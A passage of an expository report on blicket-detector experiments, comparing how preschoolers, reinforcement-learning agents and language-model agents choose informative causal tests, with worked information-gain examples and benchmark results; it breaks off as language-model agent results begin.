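# Testing Whether AI Agents Experiment, with Tasks from Developmental Psychology

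## What is an experiment, and how does a blicket detector test for one?

A blicket detector is a box that lights up when someone puts the right objects on it. These objects are called "blickets", an invented word, and a learner cannot identify them by looking. Developmental psychologists built the device to find out how small children learn what causes what. Since about 2020, AI researchers have given versions of the task to computer programs, and more recently to language-model agents, in which a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) chooses actions step by step and sees their results. Children and language models both learn many facts about causes from what people say or write. Nobody has told them which objects are blickets, so they have to work it out from how the machine responds.

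### Watching, trying and testing

An experiment is an action chosen because its result will distinguish between rival explanations. A person can also learn about a machine by watching it, but sees only the combinations that happen to come up. Pressing buttons at random produces more evidence, some of which may be useful by luck.

Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, argue that to experiment, a learner has to notice that something is uncertain, have some idea which factors could matter, know how to separate their effects, and see which factors can be changed with the materials at hand. They look for whether children isolate possible causes more often when there is something to learn than when there is not. Playing longer with a puzzling toy is not enough, because a child who does more things of every kind will eventually do something informative by chance.

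A lamp stays dark, and its owner suspects the bulb or the wall socket. Putting in a new bulb is an intervention, an action that sets a possible cause to a chosen value to reveal its effect. If the owner fits a new bulb and also moves the lamp to another socket, and the lamp lights, the evidence is confounded because two possible causes changed together and either could explain the result. *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning* (Moeller, Sodian and Sobel, 2022) uses the term in the same way. The owner can avoid this problem through control of variables, which means changing one possible cause while holding the others fixed. If the lamp lights with a new bulb in the old socket, the old bulb was the problem. This conclusion requires that the intervention change only the intended cause, which it fails to do if unscrewing the bulb also jolts a loose wire back into place.

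Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that only work together. A lamp needs both a live socket and a working bulb. If both are dead, replacing only one won't light the lamp, and an owner who tries each repair separately may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Control of variables can also be slow. *Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making* (Bramley, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used a box with six switches, where any working switch turns on the lights. When only one switch works, flipping three together always narrows the six candidates to three, while flipping one will most likely rule out only that switch. When five switches work and one is broken, flipping two or more always turns on the lights, so the learner gains no information that way and has to test the switches one by one. Control of variables is therefore one good method among several,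 and whether it is the best depends on what the learner already has reason to believe.

### The machine and its two rules

Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the detector in *Detecting blickets* (2000). Their machine lit up and played music. Children aged two, three and four first saw an object called a "blicket" set it off. In one task, they then saw whether other objects set off the machine and said which were blickets. In another, they were told which objects were blickets and predicted which would set it off. The objects' colours and shapes could be misleading, so a child who relied on them would make mistakes. In a further task, an object was paired with the machine's lighting up but did not cause it, and children rarely called that object a blicket.

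In these tasks the experimenter supplied the evidence, so the results show what a child concludes from a demonstration but not whether the child would have thought to produce that evidence.

The experimenter controls the machine, and the objects have no actual effect on it. Moeller and colleagues used a foot pedal, and Cook and colleagues used a hidden switch. The experimenter can therefore impose any rule, and prior knowledge of electronics or toys is nearly useless.

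The literature mostly uses two rules. Under the disjunctive rule (OR), the machine lights up when any blicket is on it. Under the conjunctive rule (AND), it lights up only when all the required blickets are on it together. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the first to a burglar alarm that either an intruder or the wind can trip, and the second to a heart attack that might require both high cholesterol and a genetic susceptibility. The lamp, with its bulb and socket, also follows the conjunctive rule.

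A belief about which kind of rule holds is called an overhypothesis. It carries over to new objects, so someone who has learned that a machine needs combinations will try combinations of the new objects too. GX-Chen and colleagues define the AND rule as requiring all the blickets, whereas Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, define it as requiring at least two. The definitions agree when there are exactly two blickets, which is the usual number.

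Kosoy and colleagues let learners choose their own tests. Children aged four and five saw three objects on a screen, put any combination on a virtual detector and pressed a check mark to see whether it lit up. Once a child had made it light up, the experimenter asked, "is there something else you want to try?" The child could keep testing until they said no. GX-Chen and colleagues turned the task into a text game in which an agent moves one object on or off the detector at a time, reads whether the light is on, and can stop at any point, up to a limit of 32 moves.

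Researchers score several things in these games, the simplest being which objects the learner identifies as blickets. GX-Chen and colleagues ask about each object in turn and count a run as correct only if every answer is right. A learner who flipped a coin for each answer would get a correct run one time in eight with three objects, and one time in 256 with eight.

A learner may correctly identify A and B but still get the rule wrong, believing that either one activates the machine when both are needed. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) therefore give credit only for identifying both the exact set of objects and the right rule. They also record whether a wrong set had too many objects or too few.

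The record of moves shows which tests the learner chose, how many were different, how many explanations the tests eliminated, and when the learner stopped. A learner who answers before only one explanation remains is guessing among those left. One who keeps testing after that point is wasting moves or has not noticed that the question is settled.

A good score is weaker evidence of experimentation when an agent has enough moves to try every combination. In the five-object task of Alderete and colleagues, there are only 32 combinations if order does not matter, counting the empty machine, and a learner who moves one object at a time can try them all in 31 moves. The task allows 75 actions, so an agent with no strategy could collect all the evidence by working through the combinations, although Alderete and colleagues describe the limit as too low to try them all. The eight-object game of GX-Chen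 and colleagues is stricter, allowing 32 moves for 256 combinations.

### What a test is worth

To say whether a learner chose well, researchers need a measure of how much a test can teach. The usual one comes from information theory. Let F stand for the unknown explanation and p(f) for the probability that the learner gives to a particular explanation f. The set of explanations under consideration is the hypothesis space. The learner's uncertainty, or entropy, in bits, is

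H(F) = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f)

with the sum running over all the explanations. For n equally likely explanations this comes to log₂ n. If the learner tries combination x and sees result y (light on or off), the information gain is the drop in uncertainty:

InfoGain(x, y) = H(F) − H(F | x, y)

The learner has to choose x before seeing y. So the worth of a test in advance is its expected information gain, the average over the possible results, each weighted by its probability:

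G(x) = Σ p(y | x) · InfoGain(x, y)

If the machine is reliable, each explanation predicts a definite result for each combination. After a test, the learner rules out every explanation that predicted the wrong result and divides the probability equally among the rest. Narrowing n explanations to m gives log₂(n/m) bits of information. A test with two possible results gives at most one bit on average, which happens when on and off are equally likely.

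Suppose a learner has three objects, A, B and C, and knows that exactly two are blickets and that the rule is either OR or AND. Three possible pairs and two possible rules make six explanations, or log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits of uncertainty. The table shows the result each explanation predicts for each test.

| Explanation | A | B | C | A+B | A+C | B+C | A+B+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | on | on | off | on | on | on | on |
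| A or C | on | off | on | on | on | on | on |
| B or C | off | on | on | on | on | on | on |
| A and B | off | off | off | on | off | off | on |
| A and C | off | off | off | off | on | off | on |
| B and C | off | off | off | off | off | on | on |
| Expected gain (bits) | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |

Testing A alone lights the machine under two of the six explanations. If the light comes on, two explanations remain and the gain is log₂(6/2) = 1.585 bits. If it stays off, four remain and the gain is log₂(6/4) = 0.585 bits. The weighted average is (2/6 × 1.585) + (4/6 × 0.585) = 0.918 bits. Testing A and B together lights the machine under four of the six explanations, so the average gain is the same. Testing all three objects together lights it under every explanation, so the result gives no information. A learner who wants to find out how the machine works should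 therefore choose a different first test from one who only wants to turn it on.

Suppose the learner starts with A alone and the light comes on. Only "A or B" and "A or C" remain possible, and a second test, with B alone, shows which is right.

If A alone fails to light the machine, the remaining explanations are "B or C", "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". Testing A and B together splits these evenly, which yields one full bit of information. If the light comes on, the answer is "B or C" or "A and B", and testing B alone distinguishes them because only the OR machine will light. If the light stays off, the answer is "A and C" or "B and C", and testing A and C together distinguishes them. Either way, the learner needs three tests in total. The average over all six cases is 2.67 tests. No plan can guarantee an answer in two, because two on-or-off results form only four patterns and there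 are six possible explanations.

Testing each object alone first, as a methodical learner might, takes extra tests here, although it works well for a lamp with one fault. After A has failed, testing B alone gives an expected 0.811 bits, less than the full bit from testing A and B together. If B fails too, testing C alone gives no information, because an OR machine with two blickets would already have lit for A or B.

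GX-Chen and colleagues use the same calculation to build an ideal tester for comparison, the "InfoGain Oracle". At each step it lists the states one move away, calculates the expected gain of each and goes to the best. It isn't told that there are two blickets, so it has more explanations to rule out. There are 2 to the power N+1 for N objects, or 16 for three objects and 512 for eight. They call the oracle an approximate upper bound. It is only approximate because the oracle can miss useful tests, as the small example shows. With A and B on the machine, the light off, and only the explanations "A and C" and "B and C" left, every single move (removing A, removing B or adding C) has an expected gain of zero. The useful tests are two moves away, and the oracle looks only one move ahead.

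They print a sample run on an AND machine with three objects, renamed here so that B and C are the blickets. The agent put on A (off), added B (off), added C (on) and removed A (still on). Someone who knew that there were two blickets could conclude from those four moves that they were B and C. The agent did not know that, so for all it knew, C alone might still have been enough. It ruled this out with its fifth move, when it removed B and the light went off. The agent then made five more moves before leaving the game, all with results that were already certain. Such repeats make sense for a learner who suspects that the machine is unreliable, so counting them as waste assumes that the learner is not considering that possibility.

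A learner can also solve the three-object machine without choosing any tests, by always testing A, then B, then A with B, then A with C. The four results form a different pattern under each of the six explanations, so a learner with this list and a table of answers would score perfectly. In the rest of this report, experimenting is genuine when the choice of test depends on what is still uncertain and the conclusion depends on the results. A learner following the list meets only the second condition. If A lights the machine and then B does too, the answer is already "A or B", but the learner still runs the other two tests.

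## How do psychologists tell a child's experiment from aimless play?

A preschooler left alone with a toy will press, shake and bang it, and some of these actions will show how the toy works. To tell whether the child is experimenting, a psychologist needs a comparison group of children who get the same toy but have little to learn from a particular action. If both groups perform that action equally often, the children probably just enjoy it.

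### Levers pressed together

Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) made this comparison in *Serious fun* with a red box that had two levers. One lever raised a toy duck and the other raised a puppet made of drinking straws. Both toys popped up in the middle of the box, so a child could not tell by looking which lever moved which toy. The 64 children were four and five years old, with 16 in each of four groups.

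In the confounded group, the child and the experimenter each took a lever and pressed at the same time, three times, so the duck and the puppet always appeared together. Children in the other three groups also saw each lever pressed alone, so they could tell which lever controlled which toy. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box with a single lever, placed both boxes within the child's reach, and walked out of sight for a minute.

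Children usually prefer a new toy. Those who had seen each lever work alone mostly reached for the new yellow box first, and in two of the three groups they also played with it longer. In the confounded group, children spent more time with the old red box. Total playing time was about the same in every group, so confounded evidence changed only how children divided their time between the boxes.

Schulz and Bonawitz needed three comparison groups because the demonstrations differed in other ways too. One group saw the duck and the puppet as many times as the confounded group did. Another had the same number of trials as the confounded group, in case an extra trial bored the children. In the third, children never pressed a lever without the experimenter, in case handling the box alone made them tire of it. The three groups played in much the same way, although they had seen the toys pop up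 together different numbers of times. This counts against the idea that children just liked seeing both toys pop up together.

The study gives weaker evidence that children chose good tests. In the confounded group, 12 of the 16 children (75%) pressed each lever separately, which was enough to find out how the box worked. In the comparison groups, 31%, 50% and 50% did the same, although they had nothing left to find out. The confounded group also handled the red box for longer, which gave them more chances to do so by accident. Schulz and Bonawitz did not ask the children which lever worked which toy, and they recruited most of them at a science museum, where children may be unusually keen to explore.

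### Beads that come apart

Cook, Laura Schulz and their colleagues dealt with the problem of random handling by varying how much children could learn from one particular action. In their first experiment, 60 children aged about four and a half watched an experimenter place four beads on a machine, one at a time. For 20 children all four beads set it off, and for the other 40 only two did. Every child then saw two new pairs of joined beads, and each pair set off the machine. One pair could be pulled apart and the other was glued together. The experimenter wondered aloud what made the machine go, then left the child to play for a minute.

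The measure of information from the previous section shows why the groups should behave differently. Suppose a child has seen half the beads fail and gives each new bead a 50% chance of working. After a joined pair sets off the machine, three explanations are equally likely: only the left bead works, only the right bead works, or both do. The child's uncertainty is therefore log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Testing one bead alone has an expected gain of 0.918 bits, while testing the joined pair again gains nothing. A child who has only seen beads work might give each new one a 95% chance, which reduces the expected gain from testing one bead to 0.28 bits.

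Cook and colleagues counted children as experimenting only if they pulled the pair of beads apart and tested each bead separately. One of the 20 children who had seen every bead work did this (5%), compared with 19 of the 40 who had seen some fail (48%). All the children had snapped beads together and apart during a warm-up, so the groups had the same chance to find that fun. Coders also sorted each child's play into seven kinds of activity. Children in every group averaged about four, so those with more to learn were not simply trying more things.

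The scoring rule has a flaw. If the pair of beads worked together and the first fails alone, the second must be the one that works. A child could stop there with the right answer, but the rule counts children as experimenting only if they also test the second bead, which teaches them nothing new. Cook and colleagues knew this and assumed that children would want to confirm the answer.

These children might have been copying the experimenter, who had put single beads on the machine in front of them, so in a second experiment 40 other children got only the glued pair. Nine of the 20 who had seen some beads fail held the pair upright, so that one end touched the machine, and then tried the other end, compared with one of the 20 who had seen every bead work. Nobody had shown them this, and the researchers had not thought of it until they saw children do it in a pilot study. It was a good test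 given the children's belief that a bead had to touch the machine to work, although the machine actually responded to anything that pressed on it while a hidden switch was on.

In both versions, more than half the children who had something to learn did not run the experiment. Cook and colleagues expected this, and also expected that adding more possible causes would easily make the task too hard for children of this age.

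### A rule that adults miss

Learners are unlikely to test an explanation they haven't thought of. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014) studied whether people who see that one set of objects follows a conjunctive (AND) rule expect new objects to follow one too. Their second experiment, which has the best controls, compared 74 children, mostly aged four and five, with 82 undergraduates.

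Some participants first saw a blicket detector that followed the AND rule, others saw one that followed the OR rule, and a baseline group saw neither. Everyone then watched the same events with three new objects, D, E and F. D failed to light the machine three times on its own, and E failed once. D and F together lit it, then all three did, and then D and F did again. Under the OR rule, D cannot be a blicket because it failed on its own, but under the AND rule those failures are uninformative and D probably is a blicket.

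After the AND demonstration, 92% of children called D a blicket, compared with 32% after the OR demonstration and 42% with no demonstration. Among adults, 25% did so after AND and 11% after OR, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked to turn the machine on, 21 of the 25 children in the AND group chose more than one object, compared with none in the OR group. Of the 28 adults in the AND group, 18 chose a single object, which would not turn on an AND machine.

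The baseline group shows that children do not favour combinations by default. Lucas and colleagues also arranged the events so that D and E had each been on a lit machine half the time. A child who merely associated objects with light would have treated them alike, but children in the AND group called D a blicket more often than E (92% against 68%). Asking people to turn the machine on addressed the possibility that adults had understood the rule but used the word "blicket" more strictly. In a third experiment, 27 adults saw the same pattern with flowers that made a toy bear sneeze, and none picked out the flower that corresponded to D.

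Lucas and colleagues attribute the difference to experience. Adults have met many causes that work alone, so a few demonstrations barely change their expectations, while children's expectations are looser. Children might instead start with expectations similar to adults' but switch between explanations more readily, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter also helped participants by telling them that blickets have "blicketness" inside, partly to suggest that one blicket might not supply enough. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas, 2015) reports the same advantage for younger learners in three kinds of problem, although it is a review by members of the same team.

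The experimenter supplied all the evidence, as in the first blicket studies, so the results do not show how children choose tests. They still matter for testing, because only someone considering the AND rule, not someone sure of the OR rule, has a reason to retry an object that has failed alone.

### Reasons for caution

Children look like much worse experimenters in research on science education. Lapidow and Walker (2020), in *Informative experimentation in intuitive science*, review decades of work in which children aged 7 to 12 changed several things at once and preferred tests that would produce a result they wanted. Some researchers concluded that children pursue an "engineering" goal of making things happen instead of a scientific goal of finding out why. Moeller and colleagues review studies showing that children in the early school years can learn to control variables when taught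 directly, but don't do so unprompted until about the fourth grade, at nine or ten.

Schoolchildren fail at something that preschoolers seem to manage, perhaps because school tasks usually involve more variables and concern things like density and balance, about which children already have opinions. The schoolchildren may also have been following a different but sensible strategy. Bramley and colleagues gave their box of six switches to 104 children aged 7 to 13, who paid for each test with a token worth half a euro. When only one switch worked, 50% of children began by testing several together. When only one was broken, 29% began this way, although the test was then useless. So the children adapted to the problem, but many still wasted their first token.

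Moeller and colleagues, who tested 57 children aged three to six, present the most direct challenge to the preschool findings. The children saw a stick of four bricks glued together light up a machine, and the experimenter asked whether they could know for sure which bricks had made it light up. The children recognised that they could not on 39% of trials, and on 22% of trials they could also give a proper reason.

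In another task, a stick of two bricks lit the machine, and the experimenter asked how to find out whether the top brick worked. The child could test a stick with only the top brick replaced, or one with both replaced. Children chose the first option, the controlled test, 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With three bricks and three sticks to choose from, they were right 43% of the time, which is not clearly better than the 33% expected from guessing.

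Children who recognised confounded evidence were no more likely than others to choose the controlled test. With 57 children, the study could have missed a weak link, but it does not support the assumption that children choose a controlled test because they see what is wrong with the evidence they have. Children who chose the controlled test were better at saying what its result meant only if they could also explain their choice. Choosing the controlled test is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a child understands what the test is for.

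Children show a similar weakness on harder causal puzzles. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure*, McCormack, Bramley and colleagues (2016) had children work out how three parts of a system were connected. Lapidow and Walker report that seven- and eight-year-olds chose informative tests more often than chance, but five- and six-year-olds did not. Children most often switched on the part that would set off everything else. McCormack and colleagues also found that children who neither chose nor carried out the tests did just as well. In *Explaining for the Best Intervention*, a thesis on a similar game with light bulbs, five- to seven-year-olds mostly made moves that should produce an effect if their favoured explanation was right. Even after an informative test, they picked the correct structure no more often than chance, although they did better than chance when asked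 to explain or simply report what they had done. Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Information-Seeking Strategies Change Across Childhood and Adolescence*, studied this kind of choice in people up to the age of 25, and Moeller and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the skill is still developing in the teenage years.

Lapidow and Walker tested the engineering explanation by having children choose between information and a pleasing result. Children aged four to six saw two interlocking gears spin together. Either both gears worked, or gear A worked and was pushing a broken gear B. The child could choose one gear to watch on its own. Gear A would spin in either case, so a child who wanted to see something spin should choose it, but only gear B could show which was true. Most children chose gear B, and those who did were more likely to reach the right conclusion.

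Direct replications of the lever and bead studies by other laboratories are hard to find, so the gear study is the closest to independent support. Its problem has only two explanations and two possible tests, which makes it much simpler than the three-part systems. Together, the studies suggest that preschoolers can choose an informative test when there are very few possible explanations, but do not reliably do so on larger problems.

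### The Box Task

Older children can succeed at a puzzle without finding out how it works. In the Box Task, designed by the psychologist Mia Radovanovic and colleagues, 100 children aged 7 to 10 had five minutes to open five locked boxes with 13 keys. Each box had its own colour and one or more copies of a single shape, such as one moon on the red box and two clouds on the pink box. Each key had a coloured tag with a number or a shape. Each box opened with the key whose number matched the number of shapes on the box.

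Before they started, the children watched a video in which a teacher opened the red box with a red key and told them that keys open boxes of the same colour. This was false for every other box. The demonstration was also confounded, because the red key carried the number 1, so it matched the red box in both colour and number. The children could not see every side of a box in the line-up, so they had to pick it up to count the shapes. The right key also sometimes failed to open its box, which added further doubt.

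Afterwards each child saw pictures of four new boxes and chose one of four keys for each. One key matched the box's colour, one its shape and one its number of shapes, while the fourth had a wrong number. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of the children had opened all five boxes, but only 15% applied the true rule to the new ones. At least 51 children opened every box without showing that they had learned the rule. *Think outside the box* (Dolek, Radovanovic and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same children, credited a child with a rule for choosing the matching key at least three times out of four. Someone guessing at random would meet that standard for the true rule about one time in 20, so the 15% may include a few lucky guessers. Another 60 children consistently chose keys by a misleading visual feature.

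A child can open the boxes without knowing the rule, because there are only 65 pairs of key and box. If the keys always worked, trying every pair would be certain to succeed. The children did not search so mechanically, and most began with the colour rule they had been taught. Dolek and colleagues found that all but four of them at some point retried a pair immediately after it had failed, which makes sense for a child who suspects a stiff lock or a clumsy hand. According to Qin and colleagues, 30 of the children never picked up a box to examine it, so they did not collect the information that the true rule depends on.

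Qin and colleagues fitted several computer models to the children's attempts. The best one allowed for unreliable evidence and could make up new explanations along the way, including plain lists of which key opens which box. A child with such a list can open all five boxes but has no rule for opening a sixth. The researchers also ran simulations in which language models proposed rules as short programs. Some runs opened every box using several partial rules but never found the true one. Qin and colleagues caution against treating these simulations as a model of how children think, partly because the prompts made the numbers more obvious and the programs examined the boxes more systematically than children did.

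### The standard for an experiment

To claim that someone is experimenting, a researcher has to change what there is to learn while keeping the materials the same. The informative action must become more common when the learner can learn more from it, and other activity must stay about level. The case is stronger if nobody has demonstrated the action, as with the glued beads, and stronger still if the learner prefers it to an action with a more attractive result, as with the gears.

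The researcher also has to check what the learner concludes. A child may choose a controlled test and misread its result, or open every box and learn no rule. After the test, the researcher should therefore ask about the cause, then present a new case in which the right answer depends on the rule and not on remembering what worked before.

None of these studies does all of this. Cook and colleagues did not ask the children which bead worked, and Lucas and colleagues chose all the evidence themselves. The Box Task tests the rule on new boxes, but it has no comparison group that had less to find out. Lapidow and Walker come closest because the children in their study chose a test and then drew a conclusion from it. However, the experimenter had already told them the two explanations and offered them the two tests.

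## What happened when machines were first given these tasks?

Researchers began giving machines versions of these tasks in about 2020. The agents tested up to 2023 were either small programs trained for a single game or language models several generations older than those of 2026, so their scores don't indicate what current systems can do. The tests still matter because later researchers built on them and because they show how hard it is to compare a machine fairly with a child.

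Most of the agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward based on how well it did. Over many rounds, training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

### Mazes for children and agents

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) wanted children and agents to explore the same places, so they used DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional computer mazes built for training agents. They gave children a controller with the same four movements as an agent. Children aged four and five explored one maze freely, then searched another with the same layout for a "gummy".

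The children who explored least covered about 22% of the first maze and later took 95 steps on average to find the gummy. Those who explored most covered up to 71% and took 66 steps. The researchers also compared the children with depth-first search, a procedure that follows a path to its end and then returns to the last unexplored turning. When children had a choice of direction, they matched this procedure 90% of the time while exploring freely and 96% of the time while searching for the gummy.

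Kosoy and colleagues suggest that children built a mental map during free exploration and then used it. However, every child explored before searching, so the more systematic search could come from having a goal or from already knowing the maze.

These results were preliminary. The researchers gave no measurements for reinforcement-learning agents, but they expected most of them to search less systematically, because an agent usually has to find something interesting by chance before it learns to go back to it.

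### The virtual blicket detector

In 2022, Kosoy and colleagues built a virtual blicket detector that both children and agents could use. Unlike a maze, it has a hidden causal rule to discover. The 85 children, aged four and five, first watched a video of two other detectors. In the video, 45 of them saw clear evidence that one detector followed the AND rule and the other the OR rule, while the other 40 saw evidence that left both rules possible. The experimenter then told every child that a third detector could work like either of the first two, and asked them to find out how it worked and make it go.

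In every group, children took less than 30 seconds on average to light the machine, but kept exploring for about three minutes in total. The experimenter encouraged this by repeatedly inviting them to try something else. Children averaged between 9 and 15 tests, but tried only about four or five different combinations of objects.

Children who had seen both rules were more likely to collect enough evidence to work out which objects were blickets (71%, compared with 32% of the other children). They also tried more combinations (about 5.4 against 3.8), so they may have done better partly because they ran more tests, not only because they chose better ones. Their answers about which objects were blickets were clearly more accurate than the other children's only when the machine followed the OR rule.

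The "agents" in this comparison were ideal plans that the researchers calculated, not programs that had learned. One plan chose the test with the highest expected information gain at each step, and the other minimized the average number of tests. With equal weight on the two rules, the plans needed 4.0 and 3.5 tests on average. The three-object example worked out earlier needs only 2.67. The published figure of 3.5 is higher because five of the plan's six branches end with a test whose result is already certain if there are exactly two blickets.

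Children were less efficient than these plans, but they were considering more possibilities. About two thirds tried the same objects in a different order, and about 18% tested the empty machine. The plans never include either step, because the researchers built in the assumptions that order doesn't matter and that the machine is reliable.

Kosoy and colleagues also explain why it would be difficult to train an agent to behave like these children. If the agent is rewarded for lighting the machine, its best policy is always to put every object on it. If the agent is rewarded for naming the blickets, it should, when well trained, behave like the ideal plans, which the children did not do either.

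### Machines the agents had not met

The same group tested trained agents in a companion study, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022). Each agent could test combinations until it chose to start a quiz about the three objects. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, so a perfect score was 3 and guessing would average 0.

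The researchers trained agents with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, A2C and PPO2, for up to three million steps. Agents with a memory of earlier results learned best. The researchers then left out of training all machines with an AND rule, all machines with an OR rule, or just one machine of one kind. No agent did well on the machines left out of its training. Agents could quickly tell whether a machine followed the AND or the OR rule, but not which objects were blickets.

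Kosoy and colleagues conclude that the agents had mostly memorised the machines they trained on. They add that six machines may have been too few for the agents to learn a general rule. A simpler method called Q-learning, which here stored the value of each action in a table, reached a perfect score after 70 rounds on average. Such a table is useless for a new machine, so an agent can reach a perfect score through practice without any general idea of how blicket detectors work.

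Another agent, the decision transformer, learned from records of other agents' play. It scored 0.16 when the records came from random play and between 0.14 and 0.74 when they came from trained agents. Random play had an even chance of starting the quiz at every step, so it usually started before there was enough evidence. When the researchers forced 15 steps of random testing before the quiz, the score rose to 2.37. The extra evidence improved the score even though the tests weren't chosen for what they could reveal.

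Two early language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, read a description of the demonstrations and of enough results from the new machine to solve it, so they did not choose any tests themselves. When the demonstrations made both rules clear, the models named the right rule in five of six cases. GPT-3 still listed seven objects as blickets, including objects that belonged to other machines, when there was only one. When the demonstrations were ambiguous, PaLM answered that one solvable problem was impossible. The researchers printed only one answer for each prompt, so these results are more like individual examples than success rates.

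### ACRE, EST and IVRE

Three related tests used larger sets of objects. *ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) supplied machines with evidence to judge. Each of its 30,000 problems has six computer-generated pictures of objects on a detector, which is either lit or unlit, followed by four questions. For each question, the machine has to answer whether a given set of objects would, would not or might light the detector.

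Some questions need only a count of how often an object appeared on a lit detector, but two kinds were designed so that counting would not be enough. In "screening-off" questions, an object has been on a lit detector with a blicket but does not light the detector alone, so it is not a blicket. In "backward-blocking" questions, an object has been on a lit detector only with other objects that could have lit the detector, so whether it is a blicket is unknown. A program that only counted got 99% of one easier kind right, but less than 2% of the backward-blocking questions.

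The neural networks that Zhang and colleagues trained got between 33% and 44% of all questions right, where guessing would get 33%. The best system combined a network for reading the pictures with a separate method for working out causes, and got 66%. Neural networks later did much better, which suggests that the low scores did not reflect a basic weakness in them. A 2021 revision of *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020), by Ding, Hill and colleagues, reported 94% for a network that first divided each picture into objects. The network did equally well on backward-blocking.

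Researchers later gave language models the test in text form. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 answered 64% of questions correctly but got every question right in only 28% of problems, which suggests that some correct answers did not come from a consistent view of which objects were blickets. When GPT-4 proposed several hypotheses about which objects were blickets and a separate program checked them against the evidence, the figures rose to 82.5% and 59%.

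*EST*, short for "Evaluating Scientific Thinking" (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), let an agent choose its own tests. The agent was given nine objects and four starting results that did not settle which objects were blickets. At each of up to ten steps, it chose a set of objects to test and stated its current beliefs. It earned 20 points for identifying every object correctly and lost one point for each step at which it had not done so. A further penalty depended on how far its beliefs were from those the evidence supported.

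*Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2023) introduced IVRE, a revised version in which the machine again chose its own tests. Xu, Jiang and colleagues used one to four blickets instead of three to eight, told the agents how many there were, and also tested people and language models. The table shows how often each solved the whole puzzle.

| Who chose the tests | EST | IVRE |
|---|---|---|
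| Random choices | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Best trained agent, given pictures | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Best trained agent, given symbols | 11.9% | 46.0% |
| Fixed routine testing one object at a time | 36.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4, given symbols | not tested | 26% |
| University participants | not tested | 98.1% |

The fixed routine tested whichever object was most uncertain and listed every set of blickets that fitted the results. It was programmed with the machine's OR rule. It beat every trained agent without learning anything, so the agents had not even learned to test objects one by one. Under this rule, nine single-object tests are enough to show which of nine objects are blickets, so the routine should have succeeded almost every time in ten steps. Its reported scores are useful for comparison with the trained agents but are below what the method could achieve.

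The 54 people in IVRE were adults recruited from Peking University, and EST did not test children either. All three tests used only the OR rule, so they could not reveal the weakness with AND rules that Alderete and colleagues describe in later language-model agents.

### What changes when a child's task becomes a machine's

Researchers who give a child's task to a machine have to decide what the machine will see, what it can do and what counts as success. Each of these decisions can make the comparison with children unfair.

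| Change | Effect | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Objects become pixels | The agent must learn to recognise objects as well as find causes | Children |
| Objects become symbols or text | The agent does not have to recognise objects or read the machine's state | Machines |
| Actions become simpler | One action can place several objects, test them and clear the machine | Machines |
| The researcher adds a reward | Training adjusts the agent to the exact measure used for its score | Machines |
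| The agent gets thousands of practice rounds | It can memorise the possible machines | Machines |
| Instructions replace a demonstration | The text can state the rules outright | Language models |
| A newly created agent replaces a child | It has no earlier experience of objects and machines | Children |

The children and the agents differed most in how much practice they had. Each child used the virtual detector once, after a short video, while the A2C and PPO2 agents could train for up to 120,000 rounds. But children have years of experience with switches, toys and other people, which a newly created agent lacks. Language models are in between, because they haven't practiced on the detector but have learned from a vast amount of human writing.

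Instructions can also reveal to a model what a child has to infer. In one set of prompts, Kosoy and colleagues told PaLM that a striped machine needs two blickets and a dotted one needs one, then gave it two solved examples. The children had to work out these rules from the video. Even in the less structured prompts, the researchers told PaLM that one, two or three blickets might be needed, including in the condition meant to suggest no rule.

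Presenting a task in text makes objects easy to recognise, but it also removes the physical machine. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a set of written tasks for small language models, acknowledges that the blicket task may be better suited to a mixture of words and images. Similar actions may also give children and agents different amounts of information. For the Box Task, Qin and colleagues warn against comparing how often children and language-model agents examined a box, because one look showed the agent every side, while a child might see only some of them.

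An agent's failure is more informative when the task was changed to make it easier for the agent. The agents that failed on unfamiliar blicket machines had symbolic input, simple actions and long training, so difficulty recognising objects or lack of practice cannot explain their results, although the small number of training machines might. The near-zero scores of agents that saw pictures in EST and IVRE are weaker evidence about experimenting, because those agents may never have learned to recognise the objects. Success is more informative when the agent had no such help. None of these early studies tested children and trained agents on the same task under equal conditions.

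## Do language-model agents choose informative tests?

The earlier agents had practised on a few machines and may have memorised them. Language models avoid this problem because they can play the blicket game without training on it. GX-Chen and colleagues used their text game to examine whether language models choose good tests and draw the right conclusions from them. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, which were available in the spring of 2025, but the study is still useful because it separates bad testing from bad reasoning about the results. A 2026 study of adults and newer models used a similar game and reached a different conclusion about the best model.

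### Eight objects and 32 moves

The game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. Each object had a 90% chance of starting on the floor and a 10% chance of starting on the machine. A model had up to 32 moves. The instructions mentioned a hidden rule but did not say that it might be OR or AND.

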